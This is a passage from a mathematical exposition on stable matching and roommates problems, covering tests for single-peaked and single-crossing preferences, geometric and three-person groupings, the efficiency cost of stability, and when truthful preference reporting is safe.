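The test for single-crossing preferences measures the distance between two preference lists by counting the pairs of partners that they order differently. Along a single-crossing line, a preference between two partners never switches back once it has changed. So if agent j stands between i and k, the distance from i to k is the distance from i to j plus the distance from j to k.

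Elkind and colleagues' method picks two agents with different lists and compares every other agent with both. The distances between the three lists show whether the third agent stands between the first two or beyond one of them, and how far away. Sorting the agents by these results gives the only possible line, apart from its mirror image and the order of agents with identical lists. A final pass checks whether that line works.

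In section 1's income profile, agents 2, 3 and 4 are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from agent 1, and each is at distance 1 from the next, so the distances add up along the order 1, 2, 3, 4. In the temperature profile, agents 1 and 2 are 3 apart, 1 and 3 are 3 apart, and 2 and 3 are 2 apart. None of these distances is the sum of the other two, so the profile isn't single-crossing. The test takes time of order n² log n, and Elkind and colleagues leave open whether order n² is possible.

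Recognizing one-dimensional Euclidean preferences takes a further step, because a Euclidean profile may also be single-peaked on an axis where no positions fit the rankings. Suppose one agent ranks four partners b, c, a, d and another ranks them c, b, d, a. Both lists are single-peaked on a, b, c, d and also on d, b, c, a. On the second axis, the first agent must stand to the left of the second because it alone prefers b to c, and to the right because it alone prefers a to d. Doignon and Falmagne showed how to use the single-crossing line to pick an axis that works if any does. Solving a system of linear inequalities then finds the positions, if they exist, in polynomial time.

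### Small patterns that rule the structure out

When a test fails, a few lists are enough to prove it. Ballester and Haeringer showed in 2011 that a complete profile without ties is single-peaked unless it contains one of two patterns:

- three partners, each of whom some agent ranks last of the three
- four partners a, b, c and d and two agents, one of whom prefers a and d to b and b to c, while the other prefers c and d to b and b to a

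In the second pattern, a and c are each ranked last of the four by one agent, so they must be the outer two on any axis that makes both agents single-peaked. If b is next to a, it lies between a and d, and the first agent has a valley at b. If b is next to c, it lies between d and c, and the second agent has a valley there. This is why the profile in section 1 where two agents rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and two rank 1, 4, 3, 2 is not single-peaked.

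The profile of three villages and a town in section 2 also contains the second pattern, but not the first. Worst-restriction is the absence of the first pattern, so a narcissistic profile can fail the test for single-peakedness and still be guaranteed a unique stable matching (section 2). The fastest test for worst-restriction that Elkind and colleagues list takes time of order n⁴.

Single-crossing preferences also have two forbidden patterns. In one, four agents hold all four combinations of opinions on two pairs of partners, as in the temperature profile. In the other, each of three agents disagrees with the other two about a different one of three pairs of partners, so none of the three can be placed between the others. Because the pairs may share members, the two patterns cover 30 different small profiles, compared with five for single-peakedness.

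No finite set of forbidden patterns characterizes one-dimensional Euclidean preferences. Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger proved this in 2017 by constructing arbitrarily large profiles in which each agent's list forces one distance to be smaller than the next, and the last to be smaller than the first. No positions on a line can satisfy all these inequalities, but removing any one agent's list leaves a profile that is Euclidean.

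### Ties and missing names

This table shows how hard it is to recognise each kind of structure when nobody supplies the axis or the line:

| Lists | Single-peaked | Single-crossing | Tie-sensitive single-crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, no ties | order n² | order n² log n | same as single-crossing |
| Complete, with ties | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Incomplete, with or without ties | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

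Ties complicate the test for single-peakedness only slightly. The consecutive-ones table still works if it has one row for each tied group on a list, marking that group and everyone ranked above it. The looser kind of single-crossing is harder to test because a tie gives little information about the indifferent agent's place in the order. The tie-sensitive kind can be expressed as a consecutive-ones table because, for any partners x and y, it places indifferent agents between those who prefer x and those who prefer y. Those who prefer x must be consecutive in the order, as must those who prefer y, and each group must remain consecutive when the indifferent agents are added to it.

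Complete lists with ties are also where testing can be most useful. If a test shows that the lists are narcissistic and single-peaked, a stable roommates matching must exist, whereas deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in general (section 6).

Testing preferences for this structure is NP-hard when lists may be incomplete, even if they contain no ties. Bredereck and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the NP-complete problem *Betweenness*, which asks whether a set of items can be placed in a line so that, for each given triple (x, y, z), y lies somewhere between x and z.

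1. Make an agent for each item and two more agents for each triple.
2. The two agents for the triple (x, y, z) accept only x, y and z. One ranks them y, x, z and the other y, z, x. Since one of them ranks z last and the other ranks x last, y must lie between x and z on any axis.
3. Each item accepts the agents of the triples it belongs to and ranks them in one fixed order that all items share.

Any axis for these preferences therefore puts the items in an order that solves the Betweenness problem. Conversely, given such an order, placing the triples' agents after the items in the fixed order gives an axis. A similar construction with three agents per triple works for single-crossing preferences.

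With complete lists, last choices show which items belong at the ends of the axis. Most lists in this construction compare only three items, and the hard part is finding one axis that fits them all. Checking strict lists against a given axis is easy, even when the lists are incomplete. The agents in this construction don't appear on their own lists, so the proof doesn't settle whether the test would be easier for narcissistic preferences.

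### How rare is the structure?

If the agents are ordered from 1 to n on a fixed axis, the agent in position i has C(n − 1, i − 1) possible narcissistic single-peaked lists. Each list starts with the agent itself and ranks the agents on each side from nearest to furthest (section 2). The lists differ only in how they interleave the two sides, so a list is determined by which of the remaining n − 1 places go to the i − 1 agents on the left.

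Four agents on a line have 1, 3, 3 and 1 possible single-peaked lists, so 9 of the 6⁴ = 1,296 narcissistic profiles are single-peaked on that line. Chen and Finnendahl show that 2^C(n−1, 2) narcissistic profiles are single-crossing on a given line, which is 8 for four agents. The temperature profile is the only one of the 9 that is not single-crossing.

The proof of the formula turns each profile into a triangular table of numbers. Agent i's place on the other agents' lists never improves as we move along the line away from i, so the numbers in the table never fall along a row and always rise down a column. A known combinatorial formula counts such tables.

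If any axis will do, we multiply by n!/2, since each profile has one axis and its mirror image:

| Agents | Narcissistic profiles | Single-peaked on a given axis | Single-crossing on a given line | Share single-peaked on some axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,296 | 9 | 8 | 1 in 12 |
| 6 | about 3 × 10¹² | 2,500 | 1,024 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 10 | about 4 × 10⁵⁵ | about 1.2 × 10¹³ | about 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1 in 2 × 10³⁶ |

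The structure is much rarer than the stability it guarantees. About 96 per cent of random problems with four people have a stable matching (section 1), but only one in 12 is single-peaked once everyone's own name is put at the top of their list. Random rankings by ten people will almost never fit an axis. Real preferences fit one only when something like temperature or income shapes them, and even then a few people may depart from the pattern.

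### Preferences that almost fit

A single departure from this structure can remove the guarantee of a stable matching. Take the four people in section 1 whose ideal temperatures are 17, 19, 20 and 24 degrees. If agent 3 swaps the second and third names on its list, changing it from 3, 2, 1, 4 to 3, 1, 2, 4, the result is the narcissistic profile from section 1 that has no stable matching.

Uniqueness in two-sided markets is almost as fragile. If all students rank the tutors A, B, C and so on, and all tutors rank the students 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is one stable matching. If student 1 instead ranks B above A, and tutor B ranks student 2 above student 1, there are two stable matchings, one pairing student 1 with A and student 2 with B, and the other pairing student 1 with B and student 2 with A. Either swap alone would leave only one stable matching, because the other side would still have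 a common ranking. *Stable matchings with correlated Preferences* (2023) uses a similar example in proving that, if rankings are random distortions of a common order, there is a positive chance of several stable matchings, however slight the distortions.

The number of blocking pairs, however, grows only gradually. If s swaps of neighbouring names would turn a profile into a narcissistic single-peaked one, then some matching has at most s blocking pairs. The stable matching of the second profile is such a matching. If x and y block it under the real preferences, at least one of them, say x, must order y and x's partner differently in the two profiles. At least one of the s swaps reverses that comparison, and no other blocking pair depends on the same swap.

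This limit is the best possible. An example has s copies of the four flatmates far apart on one temperature scale, with agent 3 making the same swap in each copy. In any matching, one of agents 1, 2 and 3 in each copy has a partner from outside the three. Whichever of the other two ranks that agent first forms a blocking pair with it. So every matching in this example has at least s blocking pairs, after only s swaps.

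To use the limit, we need to know how close a profile is to having the structure. There are several ways to measure this, and they differ in difficulty:

| Smallest number of | Single-peaked | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Lists to remove | NP-complete | order n⁵ |
| Names to remove from every list | order n⁴ | NP-complete |
| Swaps of neighbouring names | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Finding the fewest removals that make preferences single-peaked is computationally easy when partners are removed. For single-crossing, it is easy when the agents doing the ranking are removed. In both cases, the group being removed is the one the condition arranges in a line. In the roommates problem, removing an agent removes both their preference list and their entry in other agents' lists, so these results don't apply directly.

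If we know the axis, counting swaps is easy. Elkind and colleagues describe a calculation that takes order n³ steps for each list. It finds the fewest swaps needed for each possible favourite, so we can require each agent to be its own favourite. Adding these minimum counts over all lists gives the s in the argument above.

For strict, complete lists, we can also skip the test, match mutual top pairs until none remain, and run Irving's algorithm on the other agents. Every stable matching contains those pairs (section 2), so this finds a stable matching if one exists.

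Little published work connects stability with distance from single-peakedness. *Matchings under Preferences* (2019) studies two-sided markets with arbitrary preferences. It covers matchings that stay stable after a given number of swaps and matchings that a few swaps would make stable. Finding good matchings that are a few swaps from stable is computationally hard in many respects.

There is little evidence about real preferences, and most of it comes from voting. PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contained no single-peaked profile with strict, complete lists when Mattei and Walsh described it in 2017. Przedmojski found in 2016 that some data sets come close, but these typically have few alternatives, which makes it easier for the lists to fit an axis. Sui and colleagues concluded in 2013 that Irish election data are nearly single-peaked in two dimensions if a few alternatives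 can be dropped from each voter's list.

Incomplete lists are harder to judge. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) notes that the usual measures of distance from single-peakedness apply only to strict, complete lists, and leaves open how close PrefLib's other profiles are to being single-peaked.

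## Do the guarantees carry over to several dimensions and larger groups?

For pairs, the guarantee carries over to any number of dimensions. If agents are points in space, rank each other by distance from themselves and are never indifferent between two partners, they have exactly one stable matching. Suppose A, B, C and D live at the corners of a rectangle, in that order. AB and CD are three kilometres long, BC and DA are four, and the diagonals are five. If everyone wants a running partner who lives nearby, the rankings are:

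- A: A, B, D, C
- B: B, A, C, D
- C: C, D, B, A
- D: D, C, A, B

Each of the four is somebody's last choice. With single-peaked preferences, only the two people at the ends of the axis can be last choices, so these preferences aren't single-peaked on any axis. They aren't single-crossing either, since narcissistic single-crossing preferences are always single-peaked. There is still exactly one stable matching, which pairs A with B and C with D.

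Distance is the same in both directions, so these agents have the symmetric utilities of section 2, with closer pairs getting higher utility. In any group, the two closest agents are therefore a mutual top pair.

This argument doesn't require an axis, and the one that uses an axis doesn't require symmetry. Coutance, Maddila and Wilczynski (2023) note in *Rank-Envy-Freeness in Roommate Matchings* that agents who rank each other by distance on a line satisfy both conditions.

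The guarantee doesn't carry over from one axis to several. The natural extension to d axes requires an agent to prefer y to z if y lies between z and the agent's favourite on every axis. Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with at most 2^(2^(d−1)) alternatives is single-peaked in d dimensions, which means four alternatives for two axes, 16 for three and 256 for four. Four agents, for example, can be ordered 1, 2, 3, 4 on one axis and 2, 4, 1, 3 on the other. Agents 1 and 4 are the ends of the first axis, and 2 and 3 are the ends of the second, so nobody lies between two others on both. With two axes, the condition therefore allows every four-agent profile, including the narcissistic one from section 1 that has no stable matching.

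### Equal distances and running time

Deciding whether a roommates problem with ties has a stable matching is NP-complete in general (section 6). Arkin, Bae and colleagues (2009) proved in *Geometric Stable Roommates* that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when agents rank each other by distance, even if some distances are equal.

Abraham, Levavi and colleagues (2007), in *The Stable Roommates Problem with Globally-Ranked Pairs*, describe a simple method for any problem in which one ranking of all possible pairs determines everyone's preferences. In one of their examples, a college asks new students about habits such as bedtime and cleanliness and treats the answers as coordinates, ranking closer pairs higher. The method starts with the pairs that are closest together and matches disjoint pairs among them until no more can be added. It then removes the matched agents and repeats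 the process at the next-smallest distance. The resulting matching is always weakly stable, and if the lists are already sorted, the method takes time proportional to the number of agents plus the number of acceptable pairs.

When several pairs are equally close, the result can depend on which we match first. Suppose four people live at kilometres 0, 1, 2 and 3. We could match 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, so that everyone's partner is one kilometre away. But if we start with 1 and 2, then 0 and 3 are left with each other. This matching is also weakly stable, since 1 and 2 are indifferent between their neighbours. Abraham and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a matching with as many pairs as possible at the smallest distance, then as many as possible at the next, and so on. It finds a strongly stable matching if there is one, but there may not be. For example, if three people live at the corners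 of an equilateral triangle and a fourth lives far away, whoever is paired with the fourth would rather be with one of the other two, who would be just as happy to switch.

Without ties, we could sort all n(n − 1)/2 distances, which takes order n² log n time. Efrat, Eppstein and colleagues (2019) used nearest-neighbour chains for attributes (section 3), and these avoid measuring every distance. For points in space, each step finds one agent's nearest remaining neighbour. According to Künnemann and colleagues, the algorithm of Arkin and colleagues takes less than order n² time for any fixed number of dimensions. The conditional lower bounds in section 3 also apply to points in space when the number of dimensions grows faster than log n.

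In a two-sided market, the closest student and tutor are also a mutual top pair, so the stable matching is again unique if there are no ties. In *Stable Matchings in Metric Spaces*, Karkeh Abadi and Prabhakar (2017) use this model, with ties broken at random, to describe dating sites, room letting and ride hailing. Random tie-breaking can destroy uniqueness. If two students are at opposite corners of a square and two tutors are at the other corners, each person is equally far from both possible partners, so all 16 preference profiles are equally likely. Two of the 16 have two stable matchings (section 5), a chance of 1 in 8.

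### When ideal points differ from positions

The symmetry disappears if agents don't want partners like themselves. Suppose each agent has a position, which others judge it by, and an ideal point, which it uses to judge others. The distance from x's ideal to y's position may then differ from the distance from y's ideal to x's position. In the flat example from section 4, agent 2 is as tidy as agent 1 would like, but agent 1 is three points less tidy than agent 2 would like. The example has no stable matching, even though all the agents are on one line. In two-sided markets a stable matching still exists, but there may be exponentially many (section 5).

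With enough dimensions, this model allows any preferences. Suppose there are n possible partners, and put partner k at distance 1 from the origin along the k-th of n perpendicular axes. An agent is closer to partner k than to partner j if the k-th coordinate of the agent's ideal point is larger than the j-th. So we can produce any ranking by choosing coordinates that decrease from the agent's first choice to its last.

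With few dimensions, there is still a fast way to check whether a matching is stable. If x's ideal is q and y's position is p, the squared distance between them is |q|² − 2q·p + |p|². The first term is the same for every partner, so x ranks partners by 2q·p − |p|², a weighted sum of the coordinates of p and one extra attribute, |p|². A market in d dimensions is therefore a special case of the model with d + 1 attributes from section 3. A market in the plane has three attributes, and checking takes about n^1.83 steps.

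### Groups of three

Suppose runners train in threes, and each wants the total distance to the other two to be as small as possible. A division into threes is stable if no three agents all prefer being together to being in their current groups. Six runners live at kilometres 0, 3, 4, 7.5, 20 and 21. The closest three are those at 0, 3 and 4, but they are not each other's best group:

| Runner at | Total distance in the group 0, 3, 4 | Total distance in the group 3, 4, 7.5 |
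|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | |
| 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 7.5 | | 8 |

The runner at 4 prefers the second group, and the runner at 3 prefers the first group. The runners at 20 and 21 want the runner at 7.5, who would rather join the runners at 3 and 4. So no group of three is the first choice of all its members. In a pair, the two partners are equally far from each other, but the members of a group of three usually have different total distances to the other two.

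There are nevertheless two stable divisions. One has the groups {0, 3, 4} and {7.5, 20, 21}, and the other has {3, 4, 7.5} and {0, 20, 21}. In the first, the runner at 4 would like to switch but needs the runner at 3, who is already in a favourite group. In the second, these two runners' roles are reversed.

In 2001, Suryapratim Banerjee, Hideo Konishi and Tayfun Sönmez studied groups of any size and introduced the *top-coalition property*. Every subset of the agents must contain a group that is the first choice of all its members among the groups within that subset. For pairs, this is α-reducibility. The proof from section 2 carries over, so there is a stable division, and it is unique if there are no ties. The preferences of the six runners violate the property. They also proved that a weaker version guarantees that a stable division exists, but not that it is unique. In this version, some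 members of the group may prefer another group, as long as they can't form that group without someone who is better off staying.

The weaker version helps if runners care only about the distance to the furthest member of their group. Chen and Roy (2022), in *Multi-Dimensional Stable Roommates in 2-Dimensional Euclidean Space*, note that with these preferences, repeatedly grouping the three neighbours on a line who are closest together gives a stable division.

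1. Agent b can't do better. Its nearest neighbours on either side are already in the group, and if two agents on the same side were closer, they and b would be a tighter group of three.
2. Agent a could only do better with one partner on its left and one on its right. The one on the right would have to be b, because anyone else on that side is at least as far away as c. But b has no reason to leave.
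3. Agent c is in the same position as a, with left and right swapped.

Chen and Roy could not determine how hard the problem is when runners on a line add up the distances, but they conjecture that it can be solved in polynomial time.

### Groups of neighbours on a line

A stable division into groups is much easier to guarantee if groups can't skip anyone. Joseph Greenberg and Shlomo Weber showed in 1986 that one always exists if agents stand in a line and every group must be an unbroken stretch of it. Groups can have different sizes, agents may stay single, and their preferences over the stretches can be anything.

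1. Go along the line from left to right and give each agent a *guarantee*. Agent 1's guarantee is being alone. For every later agent i, consider the groups that end with i and give each of their other members at least its own guarantee. Agent i's guarantee is the one it likes best. Being alone always counts, so there is at least one.
2. Put the last agent in its guaranteed group. Then go to the agent just to the left of that group and do the same, until everyone has a place. Every agent gets at least its guarantee.
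3. Suppose all the members of some group would rather be together than where they are. They would then all get more than their guarantees. But this group was one of the options for its rightmost member in step 1, so that member's guarantee is at least as good, which is a contradiction.

This theorem doesn't imply Bartholdi and Trick's, because the stable matching in section 2 pairs the runners at the two ends of the road, with four people between them, and here those two couldn't form a group on their own. The theorem also doesn't settle the problem of groups of exactly three, where nobody may be left over and a group may skip people.

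### Groups in the plane

In the plane, a stable division into groups of three may not exist. Arkin and colleagues found an example with 12 agents, and Chen and Roy use a version of it. Five inner agents form a regular pentagon with sides of length a. Each side is also the base of a triangle whose third corner is an outer agent, at distance b from one end of the side and c from the other, with a < b < c. The triangles all have the same orientation around the pentagon, so each inner agent is at distance b from one neighbouring outer agent and c from the other. Each inner agent therefore prefers the triangle with the closer outer agent.

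Suppose one of the five triangles isn't a group. Then one of its members must already have something better, or the triangle would form. Chen and Roy check the possible groups and show that this member essentially has to be the inner agent who prefers the next triangle and is in it. So if a triangle doesn't form, the next one must. Two neighbouring triangles can't both form, because they share an agent. The triangles would therefore have to alternate between forming and not forming all the way round, which is impossible with five. This is the same problem as the odd circles of section 4, with triangles in place of agents.

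Chen and Roy place the other two of the 12 agents close to one outer agent, and prove that any stable division must then group these three together. Like the selector groups in section 6, the star forces a particular group to form.

Deciding whether agents in the plane can be stably divided into groups of three is NP-complete. The proof is a reduction from exact cover by three-element sets, which asks whether some of the given sets can be chosen so that every element is in exactly one of them. Each element belongs to three sets and is represented by a central agent with three others around it, one for each set. The central agent groups with two of them, and the one left over marks the chosen set. A chain of agents carries this choice across the plane. Each link has a pair of agents in almost the same place, who need a single agent to complete their group. Distances grow slightly along the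 chain, so each pair prefers the single agent behind it, while each single agent prefers the pair behind it. If the first single agent is available, the first pair takes it, the next single agent has to join the next pair, and the whole chain shifts by one place. A set's three agents can group together only if the chains from all three of its elements have shifted.

The result holds for every fixed group size of three or more. For larger groups, Chen and Roy replace each corner of the pentagon with a cluster of agents. Earlier work had shown that the problem is NP-complete for groups of three when agents add up arbitrary values for the other members. McKay and Manlove (2021) proved in *The Three-Dimensional Stable Roommates Problem with Additively Separable Preferences* that this remains true when every value is 0 or 1. If these values are also symmetric, so that liking is mutual, a stable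 division always exists and can be found in order n³ time. Distances are also symmetric, but they can take many values, which is enough to make the problem hard.

Approximate stability is easier to achieve. Arkin and colleagues call a matching α-stable if agents will switch only for an improvement by a factor of at least α. They showed that a 2-stable division into threes, in which nobody will switch unless it at least halves their total distance, can be found in polynomial time. One way to do this is to repeatedly group the three remaining agents whose triangle has the smallest perimeter, P. Suppose one of them could instead have joined u and v, who were also available, for a total distance of s. By the triangle inequality, u and v are at most s apart, so the perimeter of that triangle, and therefore P, is at most 2s. Unless the other two members of the agent's group are in exactly the same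 place, the agent's current total is less than P, so switching can't halve it.

### What stability costs

In section 2, the six runners' stable matching had a longer total distance than another matching and left two people with partners 13 kilometres away. *Stable Matching as Transport* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2024) explains why this happens in two-sided markets with *aligned preferences*, its name for symmetric utilities, where x and y both get utility U(x, y) from being matched. Students and schools may care about quality as well as distance, as long as all students agree on which schools are better and all schools agree on which students are. If every student's utility from a school includes the school's quality, adding the student's own quality doesn't change how the student ranks schools. Doing the same for the schools gives both sides the same utility from each match.

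Galichon, Ghelfi and Henry (2021), in *Stable and Extremely Unequal*, describe the stable matching in such markets as the one that maximises the welfare of the best-off pair first, then the next, and so on. Echenique and colleagues connect this to a family of optimisation problems in which a planner gives each couple a score of e^(αU), with α > 0, and chooses the matching with the highest total score. The larger α is, the more the best-off couples dominate the total.

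Let the planner match x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂, and let m be the larger of the two couples' utilities. Swapping partners can't raise the total score, so e^(αU(x₁, y₂)) is at most the sum of the two couples' scores, which is at most 2e^(αm). Taking logarithms gives U(x₁, y₂) ≤ m + (ln 2)/α. So if x₁ and y₂ prefer each other, at least one of them gains no more than (ln 2)/α. As α grows, the planner's matching gets closer to stable, and in a finite market without ties it is exactly stable once α is large enough.

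As α approaches 0, the planner maximises total utility. When α is negative, the planner minimises the total of e^(αU). The worst-off couples contribute most to this total, and as α approaches −∞ the planner makes the worst-off couple as well off as possible. These are all *optimal transport* problems, which ask how to move things from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost.

In the road example from section 5, the students live at 0 and 6 and the tutors at 5 and 100. When α is 0, the planner pairs 0 with 5 and 6 with 100, which gives the shorter total distance. When α exceeds about 0.0043, the planner switches to the stable matching, which pairs 6 with 5 and 0 with 100.

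### Similar people, different outcomes

Echenique and colleagues use markets with a continuum of agents to show how unequal stable matchings can be. Suppose students live evenly spread between −1 and 0 on a line, and school places are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The stable matching sends the student at −z to the school at z, so some students travel almost no distance and others almost two units. The average distance is one unit, the same as if every student were sent exactly one unit to the right.

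Students who live almost next to each other can also travel very different distances. In another of their examples, a third of the students are spread evenly between −2 and −1, and two thirds between 0 and 1. A third of the school places lie between −1 and 0, and the rest between 1 and 3. In the stable matching, a student just to the right of −10/7 travels about 0.86 units, and one just to the left travels about 3.86.

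This happens because students from both sides compete for the places between −1 and 0. The last of these places to be taken are around −4/7, which is 6/7 of a unit from both −10/7 and 2/7. By then, all the students and places between those two points have partners. A student slightly further left than −10/7 finds no place before 17/7, and the student at −2 has to travel five units. If students and places were paired in order along the line, nobody would travel more than two. The average distance in the stable matching is 220/147, or about 1.50, compared with a minimum of 4/3.

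The student just left of −10/7 envies the one just to the right, but no school wants to make the exchange, so the envy doesn't produce a blocking pair. Matching theorists call such envy unjustified, but Echenique and colleagues say the outcome is still unfair.

On a line, the stable matching also minimises total distance if the local surplus switches between students and school places at most twice from one end to the other. The first example has one switch, at 0, and the second has three. But unless students and places have exactly the same distribution, no stable matching is best for the worst-off couple.

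### How large can the loss be?

Echenique and colleagues prove that, if utilities are never negative, a stable matching has at least half the largest possible total utility. For any couple x and y in the best matching, at least one of them must do as well in the stable matching as they would together, or they would block it. So U(x, y) is at most the sum of what x and y get in the stable matching. Summing over all the couples counts each stable couple's utility twice, so the best total is at most twice the stable one.

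The stable matching can still more than double the total distance. The argument also works for roommates, so suppose eight runners live at kilometres 0, 1.1, 2.1, 3.2, 6.3, 7.4, 8.4 and 9.5. The stable matching pairs 1.1 with 2.1, 7.4 with 8.4, 3.2 with 6.3, and 0 with 9.5, for a total of 14.6 kilometres, while pairing neighbours from the left gives 4.4. If a couple's utility is 10 minus their distance, the totals are 25.4 and 35.6, so the stable matching achieves 71 per cent of the maximum, in line with the theorem. Adding a second copy of the eight, starting 9.4 kilometres past the last runner, raises the total distances to 48 and 8.8 kilometres.

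The guarantee also gets weaker if partners value the same match differently. *Beyond Stability* (Fernandez Abad, Klumper and Schäfer, 2026) assumes that neither partner values a match at less than μ times what the other does. A stable matching then has at least μ/(μ + 1) of the highest possible total value, and no better guarantee is possible. The guarantee is a half when partners agree (μ = 1) and a third when one can value the match twice as much as the other (μ = 1/2).

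They also study agents who switch partners only if doing so multiplies their utility by more than some factor. When partners value matches equally and this factor is two, the matching with the highest total utility is stable in this sense. If two agents could both more than double their utility by pairing up, their new match would be worth more than their two old ones combined, so the total wasn't the highest. For smaller factors, Fernandez Abad and colleagues start from the best matching, inflate the values of its couples by the factor, and run the Gale-Shapley procedure. This gives the best guarantee possible. Finding the best such matching is NP-hard, even when the factor is only slightly more than one.

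Uber originally matched each rider with the closest available driver, which Echenique and colleagues treat as a stable matching based on distance. The company found that this worked well for most riders but left some with long waits, which added up across a city. It now collects requests for a few seconds, then pairs riders and drivers in batches to reduce the average wait, even if some rider and driver would be closer to each other than to their assigned partners.

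## Is it safe to report preferences truthfully?

The algorithms in the earlier sections use the agents' true rankings. An organiser usually has to ask for these, and an agent may get a better match by reporting a false one. For example, in the early 1950s the programme that assigns new American doctors to hospitals replaced its procedure because the old one gave people reasons to misreport. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns reported rankings into a matching. It is *strategy-proof* if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that with unrestricted preferences no mechanism that always returns a stable matching is strategy-proof.

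His proof needs only one market with two stable matchings. The following market works in the same way:

| Student | Ranking | Tutor | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C | B | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C | 1, 2, 3 |

One stable matching is 1B, 3A, 2C, which the Gale-Shapley procedure finds when the students propose. The other is 1A, 3B, 2C, which it finds when the tutors propose. Students 1 and 3 prefer the first, and tutors A and B prefer the second.

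Suppose the mechanism picks the first. Then tutor A can report 1, 2, 3 instead of 1, 3, 2. When students 2 and 3 both propose to A, A keeps 2 and rejects 3. Student 3 then proposes to B, who drops student 1, and student 1 proposes to A, whose true first choice is 1. With this false report, 1A, 3B, 2C is the only stable matching, so every stable mechanism must return it.

If the mechanism instead picks the second matching, student 1 can report B, C, A. This makes 1B, 3A, 2C the only stable matching and gives student 1 their first choice. So whichever matching the mechanism picks, someone can gain by lying.

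Roth also showed that when the students propose, no student can gain by misreporting. Tutors can gain, but never by misstating their first choice, since a tutor who gets a proposal from their favourite student can do no better than accept. José Alcalde and Salvador Barberà proved in 1994 that the Gale-Shapley procedure is the only stable mechanism that is strategy-proof for the proposing side. Roth suggested letting students propose to colleges, since colleges rank applicants largely by grades and exam scores, which would make a false ranking easier to detect.

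### When mutual top pairs always exist

An agent i has nothing to gain from lying if everyone has to share and i's true ranking, together with whatever the others report, gives every subgroup a mutual top pair. Narcissistic single-peaked preferences always produce such pairs (section 2).

1. Match mutual top pairs that don't include i for as long as there are any. Whether x and y are each other's favourites depends only on their own lists, so these pairs are the same whatever i reports. Every stable matching contains them.
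2. When no such pair is left, the remaining agents still have a mutual top pair if i is truthful. It must consist of i and some agent j, who is therefore i's favourite among those who remain.
3. If i lies, a stable mechanism still has to form the pairs from step 1. Agent i's partner is then one of the remaining agents, and i likes none of them better than j.

A group of agents can't gain by lying together either. Suppose a group agrees on false reports that leave no member worse off. The first two agents to be paired under truthful reports are each other's first choice. If either is in the group, that agent must still get its first choice, so the pair still forms. If neither is, both still report each other as their first choice, and the mechanism has to match them. The same reasoning applies to each later pair in turn, so the false reports don't change the matching.

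The assumption restricts what the other agents may report. Any combination of reports satisfies it if the organiser knows the axis and accepts only narcissistic rankings that are single-peaked on that axis. Checking that each list is single-peaked on *some* axis would not exclude any list, because every ranking is single-peaked on some axis. If agents may submit any ranking, some combinations have no stable matching, so no mechanism can always return one.

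In a two-sided market, the argument works for students when all tutors rank them by a public exam score, because there is then only one stable matching whatever rankings the students report (section 5). The tutors don't report rankings, since the exam scores determine them.

For truthful reporting to be safe, the agents must also report rankings rather than positions. Among the six runners in section 2, A lives at kilometre 0 and has to run with F, 13 kilometres away. If the organiser asks for addresses and A claims to live at kilometre 2.4, between B and C, then A and B appear to be each other's nearest neighbours. The mechanism pairs A with B, who is A's first choice, although B would rather run with C. The proof does not apply here because A's report changes A's place in everybody else's ranking.

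### Single-peaked preferences without narcissism

Single-peakedness alone doesn't make truth-telling safe. In the market with three students and three tutors, the students' rankings are single-peaked on the axis A, B, C, and the tutors' on the axis 2, 1, 3. Both false rankings fit these axes too. The preferences are also single-crossing on both sides, with or without the false rankings, so an organiser who checked for both properties would still accept the reports that manipulate the outcome.

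Bade proves the same for roommates who may stay single. The proof uses the four-agent profile from section 4, which has two stable matchings:

- agent 1: 4, 3, 2, 1
- agent 2: 3, 4, 2, 1
- agent 3: 1, 2, 3, 4
- agent 4: 2, 1, 3, 4

If the mechanism picks 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, agent 4 can report 2, 3, 4, 1. This list places living alone above living with 1, and it makes 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 the only stable matching. If the mechanism instead picks 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, agent 2 can report 3, 2, 1, 4. This rules out 4 as a partner and makes 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 the only stable matching. Both false lists are single-peaked on the axis 1, 2, 3, 4. The result extends to any larger number of agents, since we can add people who rank themselves first and so stay single.

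Agents 1 and 3 can't use this trick. Agent 3's favourite is at the left end of the axis, and the only single-peaked list with that favourite is 1, 2, 3, 4. So agent 3 can't claim to accept 1 but not 2. Single-peakedness rules out some lies, which will matter when we require something weaker than stability.

Künnemann and colleagues show that stability and truthfulness also conflict in the models of section 3. No stable mechanism is strategy-proof when agents have at least two attributes, when each side uses at least two lists, or when agents are points in a space of two or more dimensions, unless the preferences are narcissistic. This holds even though an agent who can only choose a few weights has far fewer ways to lie than one who can submit any ranking.

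### Top dominance

In the first example, tutor A's true list is 1, 3, 2 and its false one is 1, 2, 3. Both put student 1 on top and differ only in the order of the other two. Alcalde and Barberà's condition of *top dominance* rules out such pairs of lists. A set of admissible lists satisfies it if any two lists in the set that agree on the best of three partners also agree on the order of the other two. If the tutors' admissible lists satisfy top dominance, the Gale-Shapley procedure with students proposing is strategy-proof for the tutors as well as the students.

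Mandal (2023), in *Compatibility between stability and strategy-proofness with single-peaked preferences on trees*, determines when single-peaked preferences allow a mechanism that is both stable and strategy-proof. He allows the axis to branch into a tree, as in the example of the three villages and a town, and assumes at least three agents on each side who must all be matched. He also assumes that all agents on the same side have the same set of admissible lists, and that each possible partner is the favourite in at least one of them. Under these assumptions, a stable and strategy-proof mechanism exists if and only if the lists of at least one side satisfy top dominance.

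Two different lists with the same favourite violate top dominance, so that side can have only one list for each possible favourite. With ten partners on a line, this leaves ten of the 512 single-peaked lists. An agent on that side can report just a favourite, because it determines the rest of the list.

Even one list per favourite may be too much freedom. On the axis 1, 2, 3, 4, the lists

- 1, 2, 3, 4
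- 2, 1, 3, 4
- 3, 4, 2, 1
- 4, 3, 2, 1

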